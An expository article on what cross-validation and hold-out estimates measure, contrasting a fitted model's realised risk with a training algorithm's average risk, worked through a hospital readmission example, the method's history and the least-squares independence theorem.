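# What cross-validation and hold-out estimates measure: average risk versus the realised risk of a trained predictor

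## The risk of one fitted model and the average risk of a training algorithm

Cross-validation is a family of procedures for estimating how well a predictive model will do on new cases. The analyst sets part of the data aside, trains a model on the rest, and scores it on the part set aside, then usually repeats this with other parts and averages the scores. The hold-out method is simpler and splits the data only once. Both produce a single number, which people tend to read as the error rate of the model they are about to use.

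Whether that reading is right depends on the distinction between the expected error of the particular model that training produced and the expected error averaged over all the models that the same training procedure might have produced from other data. The two often have similar values, but a good estimate of one can be a poor estimate of the other.

### One hospital, one classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to flag, at discharge, the patients who are likely to return within thirty days. It has records of n = 1,000 past patients, each pairing features X (age, diagnosis, blood results) with an outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient came back within that time and 0 if not. The standard theory assumes that the records of past and future patients are independent draws from the same probability distribution P, called the population. In real hospitals this distribution changes over time, and none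 of the quantities below accounts for that.

A training algorithm is the rule that turns a data set into a predictor. It includes more than the call to a software package. In *Validation croisée*, Arlot (2017) counts everything the analyst did after first seeing any observation, including choosing variables by eye. Arlot calls it a common but serious error to evaluate only the last step when the data also shaped earlier ones, which generally makes the predictor look much better than it is. The algorithm also includes the random seed. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) write the algorithm as a function of the data set and a random number, so the same thousand records can yield different predictors on different runs. Each run produces a fitted model f̂_n, a single function from a patient's features to a prediction.

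A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores one prediction against one outcome. The usual choice for a yes-or-no flag is zero–one loss, 1 for a wrong flag and 0 for a right one. Squared error, (y − f(x))², is often used for a quantity such as days in hospital. The choice matters to the hospital, since a missed readmission and a false alarm have different consequences, but the definitions are the same for any loss function.

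The realised risk of the fitted model is its expected loss on a new patient:

R(f̂_n) = E[ ℓ(f̂_n(X), Y) | training data ].

The expectation is over the new patient (X, Y), while the training data, and therefore the model, stay fixed. With zero–one loss, R(f̂_n) is the long-run share of future patients that this classifier will misclassify. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, write it as Err_XY, with the subscript showing that it depends on the training features and responses.

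The average risk takes one more expectation, over the training data (and the seed):

μ_n = E[ R(f̂_n) ].

Bates and colleagues write μ_n as Err. If a great many hospitals each drew their own 1,000 records from the same P and ran the same code, each would get its own classifier with its own realised risk, and μ_n would be the mean of those risks.

Before the hospital has its records, R(f̂_n) is a random variable with mean μ_n and some spread. Once the records are in and the model is trained, R(f̂_n) is a fixed but unknown number. The average risk μ_n depends only on P, the algorithm and n, so it is the same whichever records the hospital gets.

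A case simple enough to compute by hand shows how the two come apart. Let the hospital predict length of stay with no features at all, by quoting the average ȳ of n past stays. If stays have mean m and variance σ², then under squared error

R(f̂_n) = σ² + (ȳ − m)²  and  μ_n = σ² + σ²/n.

The σ² term is the variance among patients, which no constant prediction can remove. The other term in R(f̂_n) is the squared difference between this sample's average and m. With σ = 4 days and n = 25, the average risk is 16.64. A hospital whose sample average equals m has a realised risk of 16. One whose average is off by 1.6 days, or two standard errors, has a realised risk of 18.56, and roughly one hospital in twenty has an average at least that far from m. Neither hospital can tell from the formula which case it is in, because m is unknown.

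For more flexible algorithms, the spread can have less obvious causes. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) cites Leo Breiman's finding that adding or deleting a few training points can change a decision tree drastically. He also notes that a trained neural network depends on its random starting weights, even when the training data do not change.

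### Training error

The phrase "risk given the training data" invites a misreading. Conditioning on the training data settles which model is under discussion, but the cases that test the model are still new ones. The average loss of the model on the very records that produced it is a different quantity, the training error:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f̂_n(x_i), y_i).

In the length-of-stay example its expected value is σ² − σ²/n, or 15.36. That is lower than 16, the best that any constant prediction can achieve on new patients, because ȳ is the constant that minimises squared error on those 25 stays. More generally, Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that noise in the training data affects both the fit and its evaluation. Bradley Efron named the resulting gap between training error and risk "optimism" in 1986. Here it averages 2σ²/n, or 1.28.

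The gap between training error and the risk on new patients can be arbitrarily large. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts that a patient will have the same outcome as the most similar past patient. When it is tested on its own training records, each patient's closest match is that same patient. Unless duplicate records have different outcomes, the training error is therefore zero, however badly the classifier predicts outcomes for new patients on the ward.

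Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Lei uses "in-sample risk" to mean training error, but Bates and colleagues use "in-sample error" to mean the error on fresh responses at the same feature values as in the training set. Classical criteria such as Mallows's C_p estimate the latter.

### Hold-out and K-fold as procedures

The hold-out procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick some of the n records at random as the training part. The rest form the validation part.
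2. Run the training algorithm on the training part alone.
3. Compute the average loss of the resulting model on the validation part. This is the hold-out estimate.
4. Deploy that model, or else run the algorithm again on all n records and deploy the second model.

Refitting, the second option in step 4, wastes no data, but the model used on the ward is then a different function from the one that was scored.

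K-fold cross-validation makes every record take a turn in the validation part.

1. Partition the records at random into K folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, run the training algorithm on all the records outside it, and compute the average loss of the resulting model on the records inside it.
3. Average the K results. This is the cross-validation estimate.
4. Run the algorithm on all n records to get a model to deploy.

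With 1,000 records and K = 10, step 2 produces ten models, each trained on 900 records and tested on the other 100. Each record is used to train nine of the models and test the other one. The hospital then deploys an eleventh model, which has not been tested on any record.

Setting K = n gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which requires a thousand training runs for the thousand records. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) treats all these schemes as averages of hold-out estimates over a list of splits, differing only in the list. Leave-p-out uses every possible validation set of p records, which soon becomes impossible to compute. Monte Carlo cross-validation draws a chosen number of splits at random.

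The splits must be independent of the data, so an analyst whose file is sorted, for example by age, must shuffle it before dividing it into folds, as Arlot points out. The analyst must also rerun the entire training algorithm for each fold. If the hospital chose twenty variables out of four hundred by looking at the outcomes, it must repeat that selection for every fold, using only that fold's training records.

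### Who needs which number

Dietterich illustrated the difference between the two quantities with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once, builds it into the machine and sells it. The company wants the most accurate classifier it can find and a claim about that classifier's accuracy. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter has to choose a learning algorithm instead, because the filter retrains on each user's own flagged messages. The company will never see most of the classifiers the algorithm produces.

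Dietterich sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types, eight of which concern a single application domain. In the table, "large" means there is enough data to set aside a separate test set.

| Question | Large data set | Small data set |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | 1 | 2 |
| Which of two classifiers is more accurate? | 3 | 4 |
| How accurate are the classifiers this algorithm produces? | 5 | 6 |
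| Which of two algorithms produces more accurate classifiers? | 7 | 8 |

The ninth question is which algorithm does better across many domains. Questions 1 and 2 are about realised risk, and questions 5 and 6 are about average risk.

Question 1 is easy to answer by counting the errors on the test set and computing a binomial confidence interval. The classifier can come from any source, and Dietterich remarks that it might be the product of interviews with an expert. Such a classifier has a realised risk but no average risk, because no training algorithm produced it.

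When the hospital has used all its records for training, its question is Question 2, and Dietterich writes that "there is no direct way to answer" it. He describes a common strategy of answering Question 6 instead, in which people estimate how accurate the algorithm is on training sets of about this size and report the result as the accuracy of the classifier they have. This substitutes μ_n for R(f̂_n), and people who read a cross-validation score usually make the substitution without noticing.

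Luo and Barber call the question about the algorithm EvaluateAlg and the question about the fitted model EvaluateModel, and observe that researchers treat them as interchangeable. In their example, a paper claims that logistic regression, an algorithm, performs well on some problem, but supports the claim with the hold-out score of one fitted model. They don't say which question matters more, since that depends on the purpose, but they argue that the answers are not interchangeable and that EvaluateAlg may be unanswerable even where EvaluateModel is trivial. Bates and colleagues draw the same distinction, saying that the realised risk is of most interest to a practitioner who deploys a specific model, while the average risk may interest a researcher who compares fitting algorithms.

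The hospital that has trained its classifier and is about to start using it needs R(f̂_n). If its statisticians write an article recommending the method to other hospitals, they need μ_n, because the readers will train on their own records and get different classifiers. The hospital also needs μ_n earlier, when it is deciding which algorithm to use or whether 1,000 records will be enough, because no model has been fitted yet. The junk-mail company's average error over many users will settle near an average risk, but each user has one filter, and that filter's realised risk determines how much of their mail goes missing.

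### From Larson to Stone and Geisser

Selmer Larson used data splitting before it had that name, in a 1931 educational study with multiple regression. Larson divided the sample at random to see how much the correlation between predictions and outcomes shrank when the equation was applied to new data. Lei quotes Larson's reason, which is that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those it came from. According to Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, Larson's reckless inferences from the shrinkage prompted Robert Wherry to work out a formula for it, now known as the adjusted R². Psychologists continued to use data splitting. Paul Horst found a similar drop in 1941 when predicting success in marriage, and a 1951 symposium was devoted to cross-validation.

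Leave-one-out came into use in the 1960s to estimate the error rates of classification rules. Stone credits Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, in 1968, with the first clear general statement of it: set aside one case, optimise on the rest, test on that case, and repeat for every case, which "squeezes the data almost dry". UCL Department of Statistical Science's *A little more than half a century ago* (2024) dates the definition to Stone's own paper, which seems generous given that acknowledgement. Stone added the use of the criterion to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. He also saw that assessing such a choice requires a second layer of omissions, because the choice is part of the training. He preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought sounded too confident.

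Seymour Geisser reached the same method independently at about the same time, because he believed statisticians spent too much effort on parameters nobody can observe. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, points out that a client can check a statistician's predictions, unlike parameter estimates, by withholding a random part of the data. Geisser also allowed for leaving out several cases at a time, and Arlot and Celisse trace K-fold cross-validation to another of his 1975 papers, where it served as a less computationally demanding alternative to leave-one-out. They credit David Allen with independently introducing leave-one-out as well, in 1974.

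The distinction between the two risks is as old as the formal method. The paper Stone read to the Royal Statistical Society on 5 December 1973 contained almost no probability models. In the printed discussion, his colleague A. P. Dawid supplied one, with separate symbols for the risk of the predictor based on the data in hand and for the average of that risk over samples of size n. Dawid called the first "the quantity of real interest". He said an assessment that was always close to it would be ideal, but that this seemed "rather too much to expect". Bates and colleagues have since proved that, for least squares, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of that predictor's risk, given the features.

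## What each splitting procedure estimates

A score computed on held-out cases evaluates the model that made the predictions. How well it describes the model used on the ward depends on whether that is the same model and, if not, on how many cases each was trained on.

### Hold-out without refitting

Suppose the hospital trains its classifier on n₁ = 800 of the 1,000 records, scores it on the other n₂ = 200, and then deploys that same classifier. The hold-out estimate is

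H = (1/n₂) Σ ℓ(f̂_{n₁}(x_i), y_i),

with the sum over the held-out records. Fixing the 800 training records fixes the classifier. The 200 held-out patients are still independent draws from P, and they had no influence on the training, so each of their losses has expectation R(f̂_{n₁}). The average has the same expectation:

E[H | training part] = R(f̂_{n₁}).

The hold-out estimate is therefore unbiased for the realised risk of the classifier in use, whatever the algorithm, loss function or training part. This is an exception to the claim that data splitting estimates an average over training sets. Bates and colleagues make that claim without qualification in their abstract, but their result concerns splitting followed by refitting. In an appendix they say that without refitting, the analyst gets an accurate estimate and valid inference for the model tested.

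The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the held-out losses divided by √n₂ (the formula in the appendix omits this division). If the classifier misclassifies 20 per cent of patients, the standard error with 200 held-out records is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The same independence yields test-set bounds that hold at any sample size.

H is an unbiased estimate of the average risk μ_{800} as well, but a less precise one. Its variance has two parts:

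Var(H) = E[Var(H | training part)] + Var(R(f̂_{n₁})).

Adding held-out patients shrinks the first part but doesn't change the second. With a million of them, the hospital would know its classifier's realised risk almost exactly, but that risk would still be only one draw from the distribution whose mean is μ_{800}.

The drawback of this procedure is that the deployed classifier is trained on only 800 of the 1,000 available records and scored on only 200.

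### Hold-out with refitting

If the analyst instead refits on all 1,000 records and deploys the result, f̂_n, H is still the score of the discarded f̂_{n₁}.

Proposition 2 of Bates and colleagues shows what happens to the standard error if the analyst keeps H as an estimate of the average risk μ_n. Write SE² for the square of the usual standard error. With the training part fixed, SE² is an unbiased estimate of the variance of H, so by the decomposition above its expectation is Var(H) − Var(R(f̂_{n₁})). The mean squared distance between H and μ_n is Var(H) + (μ_{n₁} − μ_n)². Putting the two together gives

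E[SE²] = E[(H − μ_n)²] − Var(R(f̂_{n₁})) − (μ_{n₁} − μ_n)².

The paper states this identity for a Gaussian linear model, but the derivation uses only the independence of the two parts of the data, so the identity holds for any algorithm whose losses have finite variance.

The usual standard error reflects only how the average loss of one fixed model varies with the choice of test cases. It leaves out how the tested model's realised risk varies with the choice of training cases, and the sample-size bias, which is the difference between the average risks of models trained on n₁ and on n cases. Neither omission matters when the analyst deploys f̂_{n₁}, because R(f̂_{n₁}) is then the target. If the analyst instead refits on all n cases, the confidence interval stays numerically the same, but the quantity it should cover changes.

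Least squares is a case where one can compute both omissions. Let the outcome be a linear function of p Gaussian features plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let the algorithm be ordinary least squares with no intercept. The realised risk is

R(f̂_n) = 1 + (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ),

where θ holds the true coefficients, θ̂ the fitted ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Averaging over the noise, with the features fixed, turns the second term into the trace of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaging that over Gaussian features, with the known mean of the inverse Wishart distribution, gives the average risk:

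μ_n = 1 + p/(n − p − 1), for n > p + 1.

With n = 100 and p = 20, the average risk is 1.253. An 80/20 split trains on only 80 cases, which raises the average risk to 1.339. The squared bias is 0.007, the variance of the tested model's realised risk is 0.016, and the expected SE² is 0.181. These add up to a mean squared error of 0.204, so the analyst reports a standard error of about 0.43 when the root mean squared error is 0.45.

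An understatement of 6 per cent fits the paper's conclusion, in its body, that the effect is no cause for practical concern. In the abstract of the published version, Bates and colleagues are stricter, writing that one "should not refit the model on the combined data" when producing confidence intervals this way. With 60 features instead of 20, the abstract looks closer to the truth. The average risk is then 4.16 at 80 cases and 2.54 at 100, and the standard error is about 1.4 when the typical error is about 2.5. But refitting also helps most in this case, so an analyst who followed the abstract's advice would get a valid interval for a much worse model.

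The standard error falls short by a little more when the target is the realised risk of the refitted model rather than the average risk. Bates and colleagues show that, in the same linear model with p growing in proportion to n, the shortfall also includes the variance of R(f̂_n), because H is almost uncorrelated with R(f̂_n).

### K-fold cross-validation

For K-fold cross-validation, write f̂^(−k) for the model trained without fold k, and L_k for its average loss on fold k. The average of the K realised risks is the fold-model risk:

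R̄_K = (1/K) Σ R(f̂^(−k)).

Bates and colleagues call it the k-fold test error, and Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, calls it the CV ensemble prediction risk. Each fold taken alone is a hold-out without refitting, so

E[L_k | records outside fold k] = R(f̂^(−k)).

The records outside fold k are n(K−1)/K independent draws from P. Averaging over them gives E[L_k] = μ_{n(K−1)/K}, and averaging over the folds gives

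E[cross-validation estimate] = E[R̄_K] = μ_{n(K−1)/K}.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use exchangeability to show in one line that the expected loss on a held-out case equals the average risk over training sets of the same size as the remaining data. The held-out case and the remaining data have the same joint distribution as a new case and a training set of that size. The argument needs no assumption about the model, which in their paper is a neural network.

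"Unbiased" has a weaker meaning for cross-validation than for the hold-out. The hold-out estimate is unbiased over test cases with the tested model held fixed. In cross-validation, every record helps to train some of the models, so we cannot hold all K models fixed and still draw fresh test cases. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its difference from the fold-model risk averages zero over data sets, and an estimate can satisfy that while hardly following its target at all. In a simulation of least squares with n = 100 and p = 20, Bates and colleagues found a correlation of only 8.5 per cent between the cross-validation estimate and the fold-model risk. For practical purposes, then, the target is the average risk at a training size of n(K−1)/K cases.

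Arlot points out that this expectation depends on the size of the training parts, not on the number of splits. In the hospital example, ten-fold cross-validation, one 900/100 hold-out and a thousand random 900/100 splits all have expectation μ_{900}. Arlot also proves that the average over several splits of a given size never has a larger variance than the estimate from one such split.

Applied researchers have long known this, though their wording is inconsistent. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, a 2003 review for cancer researchers, first calls the cross-validated error rate an estimate of the error to expect from "this model". A paragraph later, it correctly attributes the error rate to the algorithm.

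### Fold models and the deployed model

Ten models trained on nine tenths of the data can differ in risk from the one trained on all of it. Huang examined this gap for linear classifiers that minimise a weighted sum of the two kinds of misclassification on the training data. The gap between the fold models' risk and the deployed model's realised risk shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3) for the weighted sum, but only at n^(−1/3) for the error rate within a single class. The plain training error approaches the deployed model's single-class error rate faster, at n^(−1/2).

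This happens because the classifier sits near the minimum of the total risk, where the surface is flat, so small differences among the fitted models barely change the total but do change how it divides between false alarms and missed cases. In one of Huang's simulations, with three features and 400 cases per class, ten-fold cross-validation was off by 2.9 percentage points on average for the deployed classifier's false-alarm rate, while the training error was off by 2.4. For the total risk, cross-validation was closer, as usual, with an average error of 1.0 points against 1.7. A hospital that cares about missed readmissions and false alarms separately should not assume that a good estimate of the total risk means a good estimate of each.

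### The sample-size bias

Cross-validation aims at the average risk for a smaller training set, and most algorithms do worse with fewer cases, so it usually overstates the error. For least squares with n = 100, p = 20 and noise variance 1, the average risk at the full sample size is 1.253, and the formula gives these targets:

| Folds | Cases per fold model | Average risk targeted | Overstatement |
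|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.690 | 0.436 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.339 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.290 | 0.037 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 1.256 | 0.003 |

The expected estimate is typically larger than the average risk, although a sentence in section 3.3 of Bates and colleagues mistakenly says it is smaller. In their own simulated logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 features, the average error was 28.7 per cent, while the ten-fold estimate averaged 30.4 per cent and the estimate from an 80/20 split averaged 33.3 per cent. *Estimating misclassification error*, a 2012 simulation study with one to five features, also found a consistent but modest upward bias in K-fold cross-validation. In a recent tutorial, *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn that the direction of the bias reverses when a study reports accuracy, so a pessimistic estimate is biased upwards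 for error but downwards for accuracy.

The overstatement usually occurs, but not always, because average risk does not always fall as the sample size n grows. Luc Devroye and colleagues called a rule "smart" if its average risk never rises with n, whatever the population. Arlot notes that the nearest-neighbour classifier is not smart, and neither are some kernel classifiers with a fixed window. Devroye's group conjectured that no smart rule can approach the best possible risk on every population.

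The bias matters more when it is large relative to the random error of the estimate. In the example, a mean of 100 such squared errors would have a standard error of about 0.18 if the errors were independent. The bias of ten-fold cross-validation is 0.037, about a fifth of that.

The comparison changes with the number of features, p. If p stays fixed while n grows, the average risk often behaves like α + β/n, where α is the part that more data cannot remove. K-fold cross-validation then has a bias of β/((K−1)n). It leaves α unchanged but multiplies the β/n part by K/(K−1), an increase of 11 per cent with ten folds. The length-of-stay predictor fits this form exactly. With 25 stays and five folds, cross-validation estimates an average risk of 16.80 instead of 16.64. As n grows, this bias, of order 1/n, soon becomes negligible beside the standard error, of order 1/√n.

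If p grows in proportion to n and the model uses all the features, the bias does not vanish. In the least-squares example with five cases per feature, the average risk tends to 1.25 as n increases and the ten-fold target tends to 1.286, so the gap settles at 0.036. The standard error keeps falling and, on the same simple calculation, reaches 0.036 at about 2,600 cases. In the simulations that Bates and colleagues plotted, the samples were still small enough for the variance to outweigh the bias.

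The bias from training on fewer points is harder to predict in sparse problems, where only a few of very many features matter. Bates and colleagues cite an "all-or-nothing" phenomenon in sparse regression, where recovering the informative features goes from almost impossible to almost fully possible around a critical sample size. If the full sample size n is just above that threshold and the fold models' training size n(K−1)/K is just below it, the fold models can do badly where the deployed model does well, and the cross-validation score will then be far too pessimistic.

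Algorithmic stability does not remove the bias either. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, split the error of cross-validation, as an estimate of the deployed model's realised risk, into two pieces:

estimate − R(f̂_n) = (estimate − R̄_K) + (R̄_K − R(f̂_n)).

They assume that removing one of n training cases changes the loss on any case by at most C/n. The first piece then shrinks as 1/√n. For the second, removing a whole fold changes the loss by at most the sum of C/i for i from just above n(K−1)/K to n, which is at most C·log(K/(K−1)). With ten folds this is 0.105C, regardless of n. To show that the error can be this large, they construct a regularised regression whose expected error is about that size. The construction is a worst case, though. A bounded loss cannot keep falling at that rate forever, and their theorem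 covers sample sizes only up to e^M, where M is the bound on the loss.

More folds reduce the bias in all of these settings but require more training runs. In 1989, Prabir Burman proposed a correction that takes less computation. It adds the training error of the deployed model to the cross-validation estimate and subtracts the average loss of the fold models on the full data set. Arlot shows that the result is exactly unbiased for μ_n if the expected optimism is proportional to 1/n, as it is for the length-of-stay predictor. For least squares with n = 100 and p = 20, that condition holds only roughly, but the correction still cuts the ten-fold bias from 0.037 to 0.008. Aghbalou and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate also works for uniformly stable algorithms in general. Huang similarly corrects the training error of the deployed classifier by estimating the optimism of the fold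 models and shrinking it to allow for the larger sample.

Removing bias does not always make an estimate much more accurate. Iyengar et al. (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-Sample Model Performance?*, compared leave-one-out with the training error and found that the reduction in bias from leave-one-out can be negligible relative to the variability of the evaluation.

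In the table below, n₁ is the number of cases in the training part of a split.

| Procedure | Model tested | Model deployed | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out without refitting | One model, n₁ cases | The same model | Its realised risk, R(f̂_{n₁}) |
| Hold-out with refitting | One model, n₁ cases | A new model, all n cases | Realised risk of the discarded model; on average μ_{n₁} |
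| Monte Carlo cross-validation | One model per split, n₁ cases each | A new model, all n cases | μ_{n₁} |
| K-fold cross-validation | K models, n(K−1)/K cases each | A new model, all n cases | Expected fold-model risk, μ_{n(K−1)/K} |
| Leave-one-out | n models, n − 1 cases each | A new model, all n cases | μ_{n−1} |
| K-fold with Burman's correction | K fold models, plus the deployed model on its own training data | The model trained on all n cases | μ_n, exactly or approximately |

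## Why cross-validation carries no information about realised risk in least squares

In least squares, the hospital's cross-validation estimate does not tend to be higher when its model happens to be bad than when it happens to be good, even though the estimate and the model come from the same records. The reason is easiest to see with the length-of-stay predictor, which has no features and predicts ȳ, the average of n past stays.

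### The average of ten stays

Suppose that stays follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance σ², although real stays are skewed, with a few very long ones. Under squared error the realised risk is σ² + (ȳ − m)², so it depends on the sample only through the distance between ȳ and m.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the average of the other stays misses stay i by

y_i − ȳ^(−i) = (n/(n − 1)) (y_i − ȳ).

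Squaring these misses and averaging them gives

leave-one-out estimate = (n/(n − 1)) s²,

where s² = Σ(y_i − ȳ)²/(n − 1) is the usual sample variance. The expected value is σ² + σ²/(n − 1), which is the average risk with n − 1 stays, as it should be.

The formula measures every stay from the sample's own average. If every stay were longer by the same amount, ȳ would move and the realised risk would change, but the estimate would stay exactly where it was. Take σ² = 1 and two samples of ten stays, the second of which is the first with 0.6 days added to each stay:

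| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Five at m − 0.9, five at m + 0.9 | Five at m − 0.3, five at m + 1.5 |
| Error of the average, ȳ − m | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sample variance s² | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Realised risk | 1.00 | 1.36 |

In both samples, a prediction fitted to nine of the stays always misses the omitted one by exactly a day, so the cross-validation scores are identical. But sample A produces the best predictor any hospital could get, while only about one hospital in seventeen would get a predictor as bad as sample B's or worse.

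Two samples with the same score don't yet prove that the score is useless, since a high score might still go with a bad average more often than not. Gaussian data rule this out. The average ȳ has zero covariance with each distance y_i − ȳ, and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. The distances therefore have the same distribution whether ȳ is exactly right or 0.6 days off, and so does any score that depends only on them. Among hospitals that all draw ten stays from this population, those with a score of 1.8 have predictors no worse, on the whole, than those with a score of 0.5. (The Gaussian is the only distribution for which the sample mean and the sample variance are independent.)

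This may seem to contradict what the hold-out estimate can do, since a hold-out score does carry information about the model it tests. Splitting the stays into two equal halves, with averages a and b, resolves the puzzle. If the hospital trains on the first half and tests on the second, the score depends on the gap a − b, and a large gap is a sign that a may be far from m. But after refitting, the hospital quotes (a + b)/2. The error of the tested predictor splits into two parts:

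a − m = ((a + b)/2 − m) + (a − b)/2.

The first part is the error of the pooled average, and it is independent of the gap. The score carries information about the second part, which the pooled average does not contain. Refitting therefore removes from the hospital's predictor exactly the error that the test could detect.

### Linear invariance

The same argument works for regression. Suppose the outcomes follow the linear model y_i = x_iᵀθ + ε_i, where the noise ε_i is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of the features, and we fit θ by ordinary least squares on p features. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors x_i, and let R̂ be any estimate of the risk, such as a cross-validation estimate.

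For the average, the argument turned on adding a constant to every stay. The counterpart in regression is to add a linear function of the features, x_iᵀκ, to every response. Bates and colleagues call an estimate linearly invariant if this never changes it:

R̂((x_1, y_1 + x_1ᵀκ), …, (x_n, y_n + x_nᵀκ)) = R̂((x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n)) for every vector κ.

If the estimate uses random folds, both sides use the same folds. The definition is purely arithmetic and requires no assumptions about where the data come from.

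The cross-validation estimate for least squares does not change when x_iᵀκ is added to every response y_i. The coefficients fitted outside each fold increase by exactly κ, so the prediction for a held-out case i increases by x_iᵀκ. The held-out response increases by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. This is true of every case in every fold, so the average squared difference does not change either. The result holds for any number of folds, as long as every training part has enough cases to determine the coefficients.

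A linearly invariant estimate can depend on the responses only through the residuals r_i = y_i − x_iᵀθ̂, the errors that the full model makes on its own training data. To see this, choose κ = −θ̂. The shifted responses are then the residuals themselves, and by invariance the estimate computed from them equals the original one. For leave-one-out the dependence has an explicit form, which Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, use as a computational shortcut:

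y_i − f̂^(−i)(x_i) = r_i / (1 − h_ii).

Here h_ii is the leverage of case i, the i-th diagonal entry of H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and it depends only on the features. When the only feature is a constant, every leverage is 1/n and the formula reduces to the factor n/(n − 1) found above. With this formula, we can compute the leave-one-out estimate from a single fit. The estimate depends on θ̂ only through its residuals.

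### The independence theorem

Theorem 1 of Bates and colleagues states that in this model, with squared loss, every linearly invariant estimate is independent of the realised risk, given the features:

R̂ ⊥ R(f̂_n) | X.

What remains of the proof is short. The realised risk is σ² + (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, so it varies from one set of responses to another only through θ̂. The estimate R̂ varies only through the residuals. With the features fixed, the error in the coefficients and the vector of residuals are both linear functions of the noise:

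θ̂ − θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε  and  r = (I − H)ε.

The covariance between the least-squares coefficients and the residuals is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(I − H), which is zero because XᵀH = Xᵀ. The two vectors are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent, and any function of one is independent of any function of the other. Textbooks have long used this independence because the t-test relies on it. The new observation was that cross-validation depends on the responses only through the residuals.

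Ordinary least squares makes the coefficients shift by exactly κ and leaves the residuals uncorrelated with the coefficients. Methods that shrink coefficients towards zero, such as ridge regression, have neither property. Constant noise variance makes the covariance zero; if outcomes are noisier for some patients than for others, the terms do not cancel in general. Because the noise is Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence.

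The theorem is stated for squared loss, but the proof works for any loss that depends only on the difference between the outcome and the prediction, such as absolute error, because a shift doesn't change those differences. Zero–one loss for a yes-or-no outcome is not such a loss.

A simulation with absolute error supports this. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, drew 1,000 data sets of 90 cases with ten Gaussian features, four of which affected the outcome. They fitted least squares to each data set, calculated the realised risk from the known coefficients, and computed a cross-validation estimate from repeated splits into 80 training and 10 test cases. The estimates averaged 0.859, close to the average risk for 80 training cases, 0.861, which they should centre on. The realised risks averaged 0.851, but across data sets the estimates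 and realised risks were "almost independent". Cai and colleagues compare this to predicting the mean of a future sample from the mean of an existing one, which is right on average but cannot account for chance variation in the future sample.

The theorem also holds when the linear model is wrong, although Bates and colleagues assume it is correct. If the true mean of the outcome is a curve f(x), the values f(x_i) are constants when the features are fixed, and adding constants to Gaussian noise leaves it Gaussian with the same covariances. The realised risk becomes a different function of θ̂, but it still depends only on θ̂. A correct model matters more when the features also vary, because a misfit that depends on the features can affect both the estimate and the realised risk.

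### Another hospital's outcomes would do as well

Bates and colleagues restate the theorem in a way that shows how strong it is. Suppose a second hospital has patients with exactly the same features as the first hospital's, drawn from the same population, but with their own outcomes. Each hospital fits a regression and cross-validates it. The theorem implies that the two cross-validation estimates have the same joint distribution with the realised risk of the first hospital's model. The second hospital's estimate is therefore just as informative about that risk as the first hospital's own, even though the second hospital's data played no part in building the model. In the length-of-stay example there are no features to match, so ten other stays from the same population would serve equally well.

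The theorem that cross-validation carries "no information" holds the population fixed, but a hospital doesn't know its population. The residuals are informative about the unknown σ², which is part of every model's realised risk, so a hospital that expected a score near 1 and gets 100 should expect worse predictions. But it cannot learn from the score whether its own coefficients came out better or worse than usual for samples of this size. If the hospital knew σ² and Σ, it could calculate the average risk for its features directly, and the cross-validation score would add nothing to what it knew about its model.

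### The risk with the features held fixed

Since the theorem conditions on the features, the natural target for the estimate is the realised risk averaged over the responses alone. Bates and colleagues call this Err_X:

Err_X = E[R(f̂_n) | X] = σ² + σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹).

This risk is intermediate between the realised risk and the average risk because it depends on which patients the hospital treated but not on their outcomes. It is lower when the patients' features vary widely enough to estimate every coefficient precisely, and higher when, for example, two features are more strongly correlated in the sample than in the population.

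Corollary 1 compares how well a linearly invariant estimate does against the two targets:

E[(R̂ − R(f̂_n))²] = E[(R̂ − Err_X)²] + E[var(R(f̂_n) | X)].

The corollary follows from writing R̂ − R(f̂_n) as (R̂ − Err_X) + (Err_X − R(f̂_n)) and expanding the square. Given the features, the two brackets are independent and the second has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes in expectation. The last term of the corollary is the variance in realised risk due to randomness in the responses, and all of it is added to the estimate's mean squared error. If the estimate were even slightly positively correlated with the realised risk given the features, the cross term would be negative and would offset some of that variance.

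For Gaussian features the last term has an exact value, which the proofs in the paper's appendix supply:

E[var(R(f̂_n) | X)] = 2σ⁴p(n − 1) / ((n − p)(n − p − 1)(n − p − 3)).

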